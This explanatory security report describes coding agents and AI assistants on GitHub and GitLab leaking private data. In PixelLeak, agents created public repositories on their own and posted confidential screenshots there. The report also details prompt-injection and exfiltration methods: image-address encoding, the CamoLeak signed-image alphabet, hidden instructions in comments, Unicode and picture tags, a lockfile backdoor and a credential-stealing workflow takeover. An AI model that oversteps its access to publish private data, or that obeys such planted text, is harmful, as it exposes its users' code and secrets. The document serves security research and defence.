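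The cause was a gap in GitHub's tools. Reviewers like to see screenshots of a corrected screen, but GitHub accepts image uploads to a pull request only through the browser, and coding agents work from the command line. Some agents worked around this by putting the images in a public repository. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. The agent ran on the developer's laptop, outside the company's GitHub organisation, and the security team did not notice.

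Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent found that it could not attach screenshots from the private repository, reasoned that it had to host them elsewhere, and created a new public repository. The researchers said this reasoning was typical of the agents at many of the affected organisations.

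One laboratory example cannot show how many of the 13,000 images reached GitHub this way. About a third of the organisations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Agents at several large organisations had found and adopted the tool themselves, but people can run it too. At one software vendor the practice spread from agent to agent, and within a week more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a reusable skill. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

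PixelLeak fits the wider definition of a toxic agent flow that Invariant Labs gave in July 2025, which covers any tool sequence that leads to a security violation. It also breaks the rule about readers that follows from GitHub Next's labels. It doesn't fit Invariant Labs' original definition, because no one injected anything, or Willison's definition, because the agents needed only private data and a way to send it out. The affected companies lost control of their data as they would have after an attack, except that no one had asked for the data and the images might have gone unnoticed.

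A count of paths based on a company's own inventory can also miss some. In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. The organisation with 6 public repositories would not have had these on its list. In the Minesweeper test, the public destination did not exist until the agent created it.

Saved permissions have also leaked secrets by accident. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command and not ask again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reported that Apiiro, a company that sells application security, found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. Developers shared responsibility,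 since they had approved the commands and Claude Code normally tells Git to ignore the file. A check on what the agent was about to publish could have caught both these leaks and PixelLeak, which filtering hostile issues would not have prevented.

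## Leaks through the way an assistant's reply is displayed

Each leak described so far left private data on GitHub in a pull request, a comment or a public repository. An assistant that only answers questions can also leak data, because the browser displaying its answer fetches material from other computers while it builds the page.

### How an image carries data out

A model usually writes its reply in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark formatting. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser displays the result. To include a picture, the reply gives only its address. The browser then requests the picture from the server at that address, without asking the user.

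A web address can include almost any string of characters after a question mark, and the server receives that string with the request and normally logs it. Suppose a hostile issue tells an assistant to read a private file and put the contents at the end of an image address on the attacker's server. The assistant writes text containing that address, and the user's browser sends the file's contents to the attacker when it requests the image. The server doesn't need to return a real picture, because the data arrived with the request.

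Addresses can't contain raw spaces or line breaks, so the model first has to encode the file. Researchers have used base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters from a small safe set, and base16, which turns each byte into two.

Confirmation prompts offer little protection against this leak, because displaying a reply is not a tool call. The user could refuse only the call that reads the private file. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists autonomous action without approval as the third element of the lethal trifecta, while Willison lists external communication. Willison's version fits this leak better, because the assistant takes no further action for anyone to approve.

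The method was well known by the time researchers tried it on code-hosting sites. In June 2024, Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* discussed a leak of this kind from Copilot Chat in VS Code, which followed earlier ones in ChatGPT and Google Bard. GitHub fixed it by stopping the editor's chat window from loading images from untrusted domains.

### GitLab Duo

GitLab's assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Users ask it about issues, merge requests and code, and it can read whatever the person asking can read.

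In March 2024, a researcher with the username joaxcar reported a leak to GitLab through HackerOne, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. In the attack described in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024), the attacker leaves a comment on a public issue and waits for someone to ask Duo, GitLab's assistant, about the issue. Duo follows the comment's instructions, reads a private issue in another project and gives the victim a link to a "full summary". The link's address contains the private text, so clicking it sends the text to the attacker's site. The attack worked about one time in three, and the version that reached another project required the victim to ask two questions.

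The researcher treated the injection and the link as separate problems. The injection was probably hard to fix, but GitLab could handle the link in the chat window, whatever the model wrote, by refusing to render links, allowing only approved domains or warning users before they left the site.

A month later, in *AI features reads unsanitized content when handling descriptions and comments*, joaxcar (2024) got GitLab's summary of an issue to display an animated image from an outside site. The image carried no private data, and joaxcar used it only to show that an outsider could control the summary. But it suggested that a reply could load an attacker's image without the user clicking anything.

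#### The leak without a click

Omer Mayraz of Legit Security, which sells application security products, built that leak and reported it to GitLab on 12 February 2025. The firm published it on 22 May as *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*.

Mayraz first found that Duo responded to instructions planted in source code, commit messages (the notes that accompany changes), and the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests. Mayraz also found ways to hide the instructions from people looking at the page.

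For the full attack, Mayraz hid instructions in the source code of a merge request on a public project. The victim, who was also working on a private iOS project, asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo followed the hidden instructions to open a particular merge request in the private project, which it could do because GitLab lets users ask about merge requests they aren't viewing. It fetched the private changes with the victim's access rights, converted them to base64 and wrote them into the address of an image in its answer.

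The attacker has to name the private merge request in advance. CSO Online's *Prompt injection flaws in GitLab Duo highlights risks in AI assistants* noted that the attacker must find out the private project's address. GitLab addresses follow a fixed pattern, but an outsider may not know the project's name. The agent in the Pac-Man run did not need to be given an address, because it could look up its owner's other repositories itself.

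The chat window then turned Duo's text into an actual image. It converted the answer to HTML piece by piece as it streamed in, but whether a piece of text is code, a link's label or ordinary prose can depend on characters that come later. Mayraz had Duo write a raw HTML image tag as part of a link, and the window treated the tag as part of the page before the whole link had arrived.

GitLab also passed the answer through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML, mainly to stop an attacker's scripts from running in a page. By default it keeps images, forms and links, which ordinary pages need. Mayraz could not run a script this way, but the leak did not require one.

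The victim's browser requested the image from Mayraz's server, and Mayraz decoded the image's address to recover the private changes. Mayraz wrote that the same method could reach confidential issues, such as an undisclosed vulnerability report. The demonstration used test projects, and Legit Security calls the final wording reliable without saying how many times it was tried. Still, joaxcar had already shown that Duo would follow instructions in a stranger's comment to access a private project, and GitLab confirmed the HTML flaw.

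#### What GitLab fixed

GitLab changed the chat window so that, according to Legit Security, Duo no longer renders tags such as images and forms that point to sites outside GitLab. Willison, in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, described the change as restricting links and images to trusted domains. One function name he quotes suggests that GitLab also checks its own relative addresses for embedded outside addresses.

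GitLab's *fix* comes with prompts for testing it. Several are requests for Duo to write links before, inside and after blocks of code, or with some characters escaped, because software can mistake quoted text for live markup in these cases. Another repeats the instructions in joaxcar's March 2024 report almost word for word, so GitLab seems to have been working on that report as well as Mayraz's. The fix is merge request 52 and went out in the same release as 111 and 112, so GitLab may have started it before Mayraz's report.

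GitLab (2025) published that release of Duo's interface package on 7 April, 54 days after Mayraz's report and nearly thirteen months after joaxcar's. The new filter exempted links to GitLab's documentation, the customer's own GitLab installation and, for the time being, GitLab's main site.

Accounts differ on whether GitLab regarded anything besides the HTML flaw as a security issue. Mayraz had also made Duo recommend a malicious JavaScript package, present a dangerous link as safe and vouch for a malicious merge request. CSO Online and Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that GitLab left these behaviours unpatched because they did not directly result in unauthorised access or code execution. Legit Security's post, however, states that GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and fixed it along with the HTML flaw. TechRepublic's *GitLab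 Vulnerability ‘Highlights the Double-Edged Nature of AI Assistants’* reported that GitLab had confirmed both.

Legit Security may have revised its post. CSO Online quotes the firm praising GitLab for patching the HTML injection, but that sentence is no longer in the post. The current version credits GitLab with patching both the HTML injection and the prompt injection, but does not explain what GitLab did about the prompt injection. In August 2026, more than a year later, GitLab still said that its guardrails for Duo's prompts reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

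The position that CSO Online and Techzine attributed to GitLab has some logic. The image leak gave an outsider private code as soon as Duo answered, whereas bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. But maintainers ask for a review because they intend to act on it. If a maintainer merges a malicious change because Duo called it safe, the attacker's code enters the project, which may be worse than a leak.

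### CamoLeak

In June 2025, Mayraz found a similar leak in GitHub's Copilot Chat. The new part of the work was getting past GitHub's existing defence against images that carry data. Legit Security published the findings as *CamoLeak*, which the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates to 8 October 2025.

The early steps resembled the GitLab attack. Mayraz hid instructions in a pull request's description, and Copilot Chat followed them when a different user asked it to explain the pull request. The repository's owner received the usual notification, which did not show the hidden text. In one test, Copilot read a private repository belonging to Legit Security, encoded the contents in base16 and put them in a link. That leak still required someone to click the link, and GitHub's pages would not load an image from Mayraz's server.

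#### Why GitHub's defences should have worked

GitHub sends browsers a content security policy, a set of rules that limits, among other things, which domains a page can load images from. An image on an attacker's server therefore doesn't load in Copilot Chat, even if the model includes its address in a reply.

Many READMEs on GitHub show pictures from other sites. GitHub makes this possible with Camo, an image proxy that fetches outside pictures on the reader's behalf. When GitHub processes a file that refers to such a picture, it replaces the picture's address with one on the proxy. The new address includes a signature, which GitHub computes from the original address and a secret key. When a browser requests the picture, the proxy fetches it only if the signature is valid.

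Together, these measures should have stopped the leak. The policy sends every outside image through GitHub's proxy, and the proxy refuses addresses that GitHub has not signed. An attacker can get addresses signed in advance but doesn't yet know the private text to put in them. The model reads the private text during the chat, but it has no signing key and can't run code to get new signatures.

This reasoning assumes that the address itself has to contain the data. Mayraz realised that the choice among fixed addresses could convey the data instead. The planted text included a list of signed image addresses, one for each letter or symbol, all leading to Mayraz's server. Mayraz also used the text to ask Copilot to spell out the private text as a sort of picture made up of these images. Copilot only had to copy addresses that GitHub had already approved.

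The browser requested the images, the proxy passed the requests on, and the order in which they reached Mayraz's server revealed the text. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual. Mayraz also prevented the images from being loaded from a cache, a store of recently fetched files, because the server would then have missed repeated letters. Mayraz used this method to extract the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from an issue in a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's code for the name of an Amazon Web Services key and leaked the result.

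#### Fix and severity

Mayraz reported the flaw to GitHub through HackerOne. GitHub fixed it by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, and dates the fix to 14 August 2025, eight weeks before publication.

Legit Security rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where scores of 9.0 and above are critical. The firm does not explain how it reached that score or attribute it to GitHub. The OECD classed the case as an incident, a category for harm that has occurred, but Legit Security describes only its own tests and names no victim.

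Some articles also give CamoLeak the wrong identifier. VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* lists it as CVE-2025-59145. That number belongs to MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), a record about a compromised JavaScript package unrelated to Copilot. Legit Security's post gives no CVE number.

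### How much each channel can carry

Going through GitHub's proxy greatly reduced the amount of data Mayraz could leak with each image request. A private text file of 8,000 bytes, with one byte per character, becomes 10,668 characters in base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. If each image address has room for 2,000 characters of data, a cautious figure for what browsers and servers accept, the file fits in 6 addresses. Through the proxy, Mayraz's method uses one image per character, so the same file takes 8,000 requests.

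| Channel | Data per request | Requests for an 8,000-byte file | Requests for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 in an image address | 1,500 bytes | 6 | 1 |
| Base16 in an image address | 1,000 bytes | 8 | 1 |
| One signed image per character | 1 byte | 8,000 | 40 |

The length of the reply also limits these leaks. The model writes a little over 10,668 characters to leak the file through the GitLab channel, but on the CamoLeak channel it has to write a complete signed address for every character of the file. If each address is 150 characters long, the same file needs a reply of 1.2 million characters, far more than a chat assistant normally writes in one answer.

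A longer list of addresses would help an attacker only slightly. A choice among n addresses carries log₂ n bits, which is about 6.6 bits if each of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard has its own address. Using an address for every pair of characters would halve the number of requests, but the hidden text would then have to contain 95 × 95 = 9,025 addresses.

These limits make CamoLeak a poor way to steal a lot of code, but they do little to protect the most valuable secrets, which are often short. Stealing an Amazon Web Services secret access key, which has 40 characters, takes 40 invisible images. Stealing a 600-character description of an unpatched vulnerability takes 600 images. A cap on images per reply would have to be very low to protect a key.

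### What each fix stops

The fixes apply to the displayed reply, so they don't depend on the model resisting the planted text. They target different ways data can leak from the chat window. The table includes the measures that failed and one that joaxcar proposed.

| Measure | Data inside an image address | A choice among signed images | A link the user clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scripts but keep images and links (DOMPurify's defaults) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
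| Load outside images only through a signing proxy (GitHub before August 2025) | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Allow links and images only to listed sites (GitLab's fix) | Stopped | Stopped if no listed site forwards requests | Stopped for unlisted sites |
| Show no images (GitHub's fix) | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Warn before opening an outside link (joaxcar's proposal) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Depends on the user |

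GitLab's sanitising failed because the filter checked for code that could run in the page, and an image tag doesn't run code. To prevent a leak, the filter has to check where the browser will send the request for the image. GitLab later added this check.

A list of approved sites can still let data leak if a site on it forwards requests to servers chosen by outsiders. GitHub's policy allowed images from GitHub's own domains, and one of those domains did this. GitLab's list would have the same weakness if any site on it did so, but neither Legit Security nor Willison describes such a route around it.

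GitHub removed images from Copilot's answers, which closes both image channels without having to judge which addresses are safe and leaves no image filter to bypass. Users lose diagrams and screenshots, but this is a modest loss for an assistant that mostly explains code.

Links are the main remaining gap. GitHub's stated fix covers only images, and Legit Security mentions no change to links in Copilot Chat, so the clicked-link leak that Mayraz demonstrated before CamoLeak may still work. A content security policy like the one GitHub used controls what a page loads, but does not prevent a user from following a link to another site. Clicked links also don't go through the signing proxy, so a single click can leak as much data as one of the GitLab image addresses.

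The attack is less certain because a reader has to click the link, but one planted comment can reach many readers. At joaxcar's success rate of one in three, if three people ask about the same issue and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them receives the malicious link is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. The link's label can give them a reason to click, and it hides the address, which might otherwise make a careful reader suspicious.

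Restricting links as well, as GitLab has done, does not prevent leaks through the assistant's own public comments. A report on GitLab's issue tracker described an invisible comment that would make Duo include the titles of restricted issues in its review of a public merge request, where anyone could read them.

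## Text the agent reads and the reviewer does not see

The invisible comment in that GitLab report was possible because the page doesn't always display everything a user types. GitLab and GitHub store the raw text as the user entered it and build the page from it. A maintainer normally reads the page, or rendered text, but an agent usually receives the raw text, because the tools that fetch an issue return what the site has stored. The agent can therefore read text that the page leaves out and the maintainer doesn't see.

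Most of the text that only the agent reads is harmless. Many projects supply a template for new issues, with notes such as a reminder to give the version number, and often put these notes in HTML comments. GitHub copies the template into every new issue, so the person filing it sees the notes while typing, but the published page doesn't show them. An agent that later reads the issue receives the notes too.

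The gap becomes dangerous when a person has to decide whether an agent should act. Zhade (2025), in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible*, asked whether GitHub's Copilot coding agent, now called the cloud agent, takes its orders from the maintainer or the stranger when a maintainer assigns it a stranger's issue. GitHub's answer is that whoever starts the agent should be able to see everything that guides it. Hidden text defeats this because the agent works from text that the maintainer did not see when approving the issue.

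### Ways to hide text

The simplest way to hide text is to put it in an HTML comment, between `<!--` and `-->`. GitHub never displays these comments. They need no special characters, and templates and bots often use them, so another one does not stand out. Mayraz used one in the CamoLeak attack on Copilot Chat, and Nakibly and Babo found that nearly all the hidden text aimed at agents in popular READMEs was in comments.

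Invisible Unicode characters are less common and harder to detect by eye, even in the raw text. Unicode assigns a number to every character, and some characters have no visible shape. One group, the tag characters, mirrors the letters of the English keyboard, so a writer can use them to spell out an invisible message. Nakibly and Babo decoded such a message in a project's README that told "LLMs, especially copilot" to praise every commit by a named contributor and to keep the instruction confidential. Writers can also encode data in zero-width characters and in variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol.

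Other Unicode characters change the direction in which software displays text. Writers need them to mix Arabic or Hebrew with English, but an attacker can use them to make a line of code appear in a different order than the compiler reads it. In October 2021, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* announced a warning on files that contain these characters. Müller, writing for the code-comparison tool SemanticDiff, found that GitHub explains the problem and lets the reader switch between the two orders. GitLab keeps the potentially misleading order and adds a single symbol, which a reader could mistake for a character missing from the font.

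On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) extended its warning to hidden Unicode text in files, because AI tools in particular may interpret such a file differently from how it looks. On 15 May, GitHub (2025) added a warning for files on commit pages. Neither announcement mentions issues, pull-request descriptions or comments, where outsiders can write most easily.

Text can also match the colour of the page, such as a white formula on a white page, because GitHub displays mathematical formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A reader who uses GitHub's dark theme would probably see the formula. GitHub removes styling rules that hide text or shrink it to nothing, so the text remains visible. Package registries and code editors that display the same README may apply those rules, so the text may be hidden there.

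Image markup can hold text that browsers don't normally show, such as the description displayed when a picture fails to load. Encoded strings are visible, but the reader can't tell what they mean, and a block of them in a bug report may pass for part of a crash log. Copilot and Duo could encode private files when an attacker told them to, so such models can probably also decode short instructions. Attackers may combine methods. One README had a comment containing a hexadecimal-encoded instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The comment hid the instruction from people, and the encoding helped hide it from filters.

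| Method | What a person sees on GitHub | Known filter or warning |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Nothing | GitHub documents a filter for Copilot cloud agent |
| Invisible Unicode | Nothing, or text in a misleading order | Warnings on files and commits; a filter in the GitHub MCP server |
| Formula coloured like the page | Blank space | None announced |
| Hidden by styling rules | The text itself | GitHub removes the rules |
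| Image markup | Nothing, or odd blank space | Some of it passed Copilot's filter in August 2025 |
| Encoded string | Meaningless characters | None announced |

### The Trail of Bits demonstration

*Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, shows how an attacker could choose among these methods. It describes an issue that led GitHub's Copilot agent to insert a backdoor, a concealed way for the attacker to run commands, into a small web application that the researchers had built for the test. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot, and would probably not have done so if the malicious instructions had been visible.

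The researchers ruled out HTML comments because GitHub removed them before passing the issue to Copilot. The description of an empty image did reach Copilot, but it left an unusual blank space on the page. They settled on the `<picture>` tag, which lets a web page offer several versions of one image. Text placed inside it left no visible trace on the page. GitHub's filter removed the outer tag but kept the inner tags and the hidden text.

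The leftover markup might have looked out of place in the model's input, so the researchers surrounded their instructions with false notes attributing it to encoding errors. They also wrote the hidden text as an exchange in which the user gives extra instructions and the assistant agrees. Copilot received the issue between labelled markers, but could not tell genuine markers from ones an outsider had typed.

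The hidden text also told Copilot never to mention the extra step, even in its plans or in the descriptions of its commands. The visible part of the issue asked for Spanish and French versions of the application, which gave a plausible reason to add a software package. The backdoor went into the lock file, which records the exact version and download address of each package. Programmers rarely check this file line by line. A maintainer could therefore read the issue, the agent's account of its work and most of the proposed change without seeing anything wrong.

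Trail of Bits published the issue and Copilot's pull request, so others can inspect the result. The firm did not report how many attempts it needed or how GitHub responded. It also showed an easy way to study the agent's input: filing an issue that asks Copilot to write its context into files. An attacker could do this in a private test project to learn what the filter lets through before targeting a real project.

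### GitHub's filter and the comment that got through

GitHub's documentation states that GitHub filters hidden characters before passing a user's text to Copilot cloud agent, and gives the example that an HTML comment in an issue or pull request comment "is not passed" to the agent. Trail of Bits' finding on comments agrees.

However, in April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported that a hidden comment had led Copilot to leak credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) includes a copy of his post. The issue visibly contained only a short debugging request, and the instructions were in a comment that the page did not display. Copilot wrote a list of running processes, with their credentials, into a specially named file and put it in a pull request. The visible request contains too little to explain such a specific action, so the hidden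 text very probably reached the model.

In the replies that Guan quotes, GitHub does not explain how the comment passed the filter. It first closed his report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied evidence about how Copilot shields credentials from the commands it runs, GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub confirmed the findings but classified them as a known architectural limitation. In the quoted replies, that limitation is the exposure of credentials to other processes.

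Several explanations would fit both accounts. The filter may have been missing or broken when Guan ran his test; the copy of his post doesn't give the test's date. The filter may also have covered only the text GitHub put into the agent's first prompt, while the agent fetched the raw issue through another tool. GitHub's wording also doesn't make clear whether the filter covers an issue's description, where Guan put his instructions, or only the comments below it. The description matters most because GitHub never shows the agent comments by people without write access.

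The documentation therefore describes what GitHub intends, but the two demonstrations show that hidden text could still reach the agent. Zhade wrote that GitHub would "attempt to remove" invisible or masked text, but then claimed that this ensured the agent received only what maintainers could clearly see. Trail of Bits had published a counterexample three months earlier. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the same filter more accurately, as one that "reduces the chance" of hidden harmful instructions. GitHub has not publicly stated whether it has closed the gap used in either demonstration.

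The promise also covers only one product. Copilot Chat read the hidden comment in Mayraz's attack, as TechRepublic noted, and GitHub's announced fix dealt only with images. A maintainer can't assume that a filter on one GitHub assistant protects another, or protects a different company's agent that fetches the same issue.

### Instructions in plain sight

An attacker can also get an instruction past a person without hiding it. The Pac-Man and Noma issues camouflaged visible instructions as ordinary requests, so a filter for hidden text would have passed both issues unchanged.

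Hidden text influences a model no more than visible text does, so an attack can work without concealment. Hiding the text keeps it from people who might intervene, which matters only if someone reads the issue before the agent acts. Guan reports that he and his colleagues used visible titles and comments to attack agents from Anthropic and Google that started automatically. They hid the payload only in their attack on Copilot, which was also the only one that needed a person to assign the issue.

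Hidden text can contain blunt commands because no maintainer is expected to read it, but a program can detect it by comparing the raw text with the rendered page, whatever the wording or language. Nakibly and Babo chose concealment as their signal for this reason, so their counts leave out attacks in plain sight. A camouflaged instruction has to fit a believable report, which limits what the attacker can request. Comparing raw and rendered text does not reveal it, so a program has to judge its meaning.

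GitHub lets users fold long passages under a heading that readers click to open, and honest reporters use this for logs. Any reader can open a folded log and find an instruction on line 400, but few will. A filter that deleted folded passages would also delete the evidence needed to fix many bugs.

Trail of Bits wrote an issue that visibly asked for translations and carried malicious instructions in hidden text. The visible request gave the maintainer a reason to start the agent and expect a new package. Removing the hidden text would have stopped the attack and left a reasonable feature request.

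### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is to delete hidden text before the model receives it. The GitHub MCP server has done this since December 2025, when GitHub announced that it would filter invisible characters, hidden HTML attributes and invisible Markdown from issues, pull requests and comments. In the copy of the code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the filter first removes a list of invisible characters, then extra text on the opening line of a code block, and finally HTML tags.

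The filter's character list shows how hard it is to separate hidden messages from ordinary writing. It includes tag characters, characters that change text direction, and the zero-width non-joiner. Persian spelling uses the non-joiner to keep certain letters apart, so the filter can alter correctly written Persian. Variation selectors can also carry data, but the code comment that lists the characters doesn't mention them. Emoji depend on some of these selectors, so a blanket ban would be noticeable.

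The HTML step can also damage legitimate text. A contributor, blackwell-systems, reported that the filter treated angle brackets in program code as HTML tags. Programmers use these brackets to state what type of data a piece of code handles, and the agent received `mut_raw_ptr` where the issue said `mut_raw_ptr<int>`. The maintainer saw the complete text, but an agent asked to fix the bug could have worked from the wrong code.

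The contributor proposed protecting brackets inside code before the filter runs. This is sound in principle, because GitHub shows readers everything in a code block. But the filter must then identify the start and end of each block exactly as GitHub does. If it treats a passage as code when GitHub doesn't, an attacker could put hidden markup in that passage.

Deleting HTML comments also causes problems for projects that use them to instruct their own agents, which Nakibly and Babo found in 178 projects. A maintainer may leave a hidden note telling an AI reviewer which language to write in, or one agent may leave a marker telling others that it has already taken an issue. A filter that removes every HTML comment deletes these messages along with outsiders' instructions. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing outsiders' hidden text and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. GitHub's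 lockdown mode also filters by author, but it withholds outsiders' visible text too.

Warnings leave the text intact for a person to judge. GitHub's current warnings help little with issues because they cover Unicode in files, while text in issues is usually hidden in HTML comments. GitHub could extend the warnings to these comments, but they would appear very often. In Nakibly and Babo's census, 3.4 per cent of issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text, even excluding markers left by common bots. A project that receives 1,000 such items a month would see about 34 warnings. Only about one in 114,000 items with hidden text in the census was an attack on an agent. The share is higher in well-known projects, which attackers prefer, but most maintainers would learn to dismiss the warning long before it was useful.

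Showing reviewers the raw text would let anyone who read it see everything the agent reads, though invisible Unicode would still need a special display. It would also fill the page with template notes, bot markers and formatting code, so reviewers who already skim long issues would have more to skim.

A narrower display would show only the hidden text that the project can't account for. The software could filter out comments that match the project's templates, along with markers written by its own bots, and show the rest beside the issue. Nakibly and Babo's results suggest that this would help a great deal, since 60 per cent of the hidden passages that their classifiers flagged as aimed at AI agents came entirely from templates. They advise projects to list the hidden markers they rely on and to treat anything else as worth a look. A person would still have to read what was left before the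 agent started work.

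## Who may start the agent, and whose words it then reads

A person or an event starts each agent run, and the model then reads text that may come from someone else. A trusted person can therefore start an agent on a stranger's words. Owners often check who started the run and wrongly assume that this makes the text safe. Both attacks that got hidden text past Copilot's filter needed a maintainer to start the agent by assigning the issue.

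According to GitHub, when a maintainer assigns a stranger's bug report to Copilot cloud agent, the agent receives the issue's title and description, the comments already posted and any guidance the maintainer adds. GitHub's filter on outsiders' comments doesn't cover the title and description, which the stranger wrote. The agent therefore takes most of its task from someone who isn't allowed to start it.

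The opposite case is less dangerous. For example, a workflow might rewrite a project's documentation from its merged code whenever anyone comments with a set phrase. A stranger can start it, but the model reads only text that a maintainer has accepted, provided the workflow keeps the comment out of the prompt. The stranger can still run up the project's bill by commenting repeatedly. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends a rate limit against this and gives five runs an hour as an example.

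An agent can also start on a schedule. Apache's *Issue Triage Agent* runs once each weekday, or when someone starts it by hand, so no stranger decides when it runs. In December 2025, GitHub Next classed schedules as safe triggers, which skip the check on the starter's role. That is reasonable for controlling who starts the agent, but a scheduled triage agent still reads whatever strangers have filed since the previous run.

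### Triggers in order of exposure

The table ranks triggers by how much control an outsider has over whether and when the agent reads the outsider's text.

| Trigger | What the attacker has to do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Any new issue starts the agent | File an issue | A check on the author |
| Anyone can call the agent in a comment | Post the trigger phrase | A check on the author |
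| The agent reads new issues on a schedule | File an issue and wait | A maintainer who closes the issue first |
| A maintainer mentions the agent or assigns the issue to it | File an issue that a maintainer will want to act on | The maintainer's judgement |
| A developer asks an assistant privately | Wait for the developer to ask about that issue | The developer never asking, or refusing a tool call |

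An automatic trigger lets an attacker choose when the agent runs and try again with new wording after each failure. Requiring a mention adds little protection if anyone can make one, because the trigger phrase on a public project is usually in a workflow file that everyone can read. The requirement does prevent accidental runs and save money.

GitHub has moved Copilot towards more automatic triggers with automations, which run Copilot cloud agent on a schedule or in response to events such as a new issue. Since August 2026, a comment containing a chosen text can also start an automation, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026). By default, automations ignore events caused by users without write access. GitHub also restricts them to private and internal repositories, according to the June 2026 version of its *About Copilot automations*. In those repositories,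 the outsider would be someone like the contractor with limited access described earlier.

Anyone with write access can create an automation and opt in to events from untrusted users. Other people, including administrators, can see the sessions it starts but not the automation itself. An administrator who wants to know whether a colleague has opted in therefore has to ask, or work it out from the sessions after they have run.

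Requiring a maintainer to start the agent makes prompt injection harder, because the maintainer can read the issue first. OpenWrt, a project that makes router software, has a *Claude Code Review* workflow that starts only when an owner, member or collaborator posts `/claude` on a pull request. A note in the workflow file describes these people as users with write access, but a collaborator may have only the triage role. The rule also restricts only who can request a review, so the change Claude reviews may come from anyone.

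An attacker has the least control when a developer starts the agent with a private request. Such a request can still lead to the most damage, because a developer's own token often covers more repositories than a workflow's, as it did in the Pac-Man run. Some tools also read an issue without being specifically asked to. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that Copilot automatically processed hidden instructions in an issue when working in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw.

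### How strangers could start Anthropic's action

Claude Code Action is Anthropic's ready-made workflow step for running its coding agent on GitHub's runners. It normally acts with the token of the Claude GitHub App, which can change code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 1 June 2026) describes several ways for an outsider to start the action, or to change what it read, and then take over the repository. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, which sells penetration testing and an AI tool that audits code.

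The action has two modes. In tag mode, it responds when someone mentions `@claude`. In agent mode, it runs a prompt that the project wrote in advance, such as a command to check each new issue for duplicates.

#### The check that let any app through

By default, only users with write access could start the action. However, the function that enforced this rule approved any account whose name ended in `[bot]`, as the names of GitHub Apps do, without checking its permissions. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub, and RyotaK notes that an administrator usually has to install one before it can do anything to a repository.

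Any user can open an issue on a public repository, and so can an app that isn't installed there. An attacker could therefore register an app, install it on their own repository and use its token to open an issue in the target project. Because the issue would come from a bot, the function would let the run proceed.

Agent mode lacked tag mode's second check, which used GitHub to verify that the account belonged to a human. In November 2025, two months before RyotaK reported the problem, Anthropic's *Security* (2025) stated that apps and bots could not start the action by default, so a maintainer who relied on that page would have had no reason to suspect that they could.

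#### From an issue to a token that can change code

RyotaK's example was the triage workflow in Anthropic's own `claude-code` repository, which ran Claude in agent mode with instructions to fetch and sort the new issue. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message from a failed attempt to read the issue, followed by suggested commands for trying again. Claude treated the error as real and ran the commands.

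Claude Code runs some simple file-reading commands without asking for approval. On Linux, such a command can read a file that lists the running process's environment variables, which included the workflow's secrets. Because the workflow also allowed Claude to update issues, Claude could copy the secrets into the issue's description, where the attacker could read them.

The most valuable of these secrets were two values that let a workflow prove its identity. The action normally uses them in an exchange:

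1. The action sends the two values to GitHub and receives a signed statement that it is a particular workflow in a particular repository.
2. It sends the statement to Anthropic's server.
3. The server verifies GitHub's signature and returns a token for the Claude GitHub App in that repository.

An attacker who has the two values can make the same exchange from another computer. The signature is genuine, so the server returns a token with write access to the repository's code and workflow files, and the attacker no longer needs the model.

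Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own source repository. RyotaK concluded that an attacker could have added malicious code there and reached every repository that depends on the action. This is true of projects that follow the action's current version, as Anthropic's examples do, but not of projects that pin the action to one exact commit, as OpenWrt does with its modified copy. Pinning also delays fixes, because somebody has to update the pin.

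RyotaK's post shows a test commit made through the flaw, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerabilities. The post gives no success rate for the disguised error message, so it does not show how many issues an attacker would have needed to file.

#### The example workflow open to everyone

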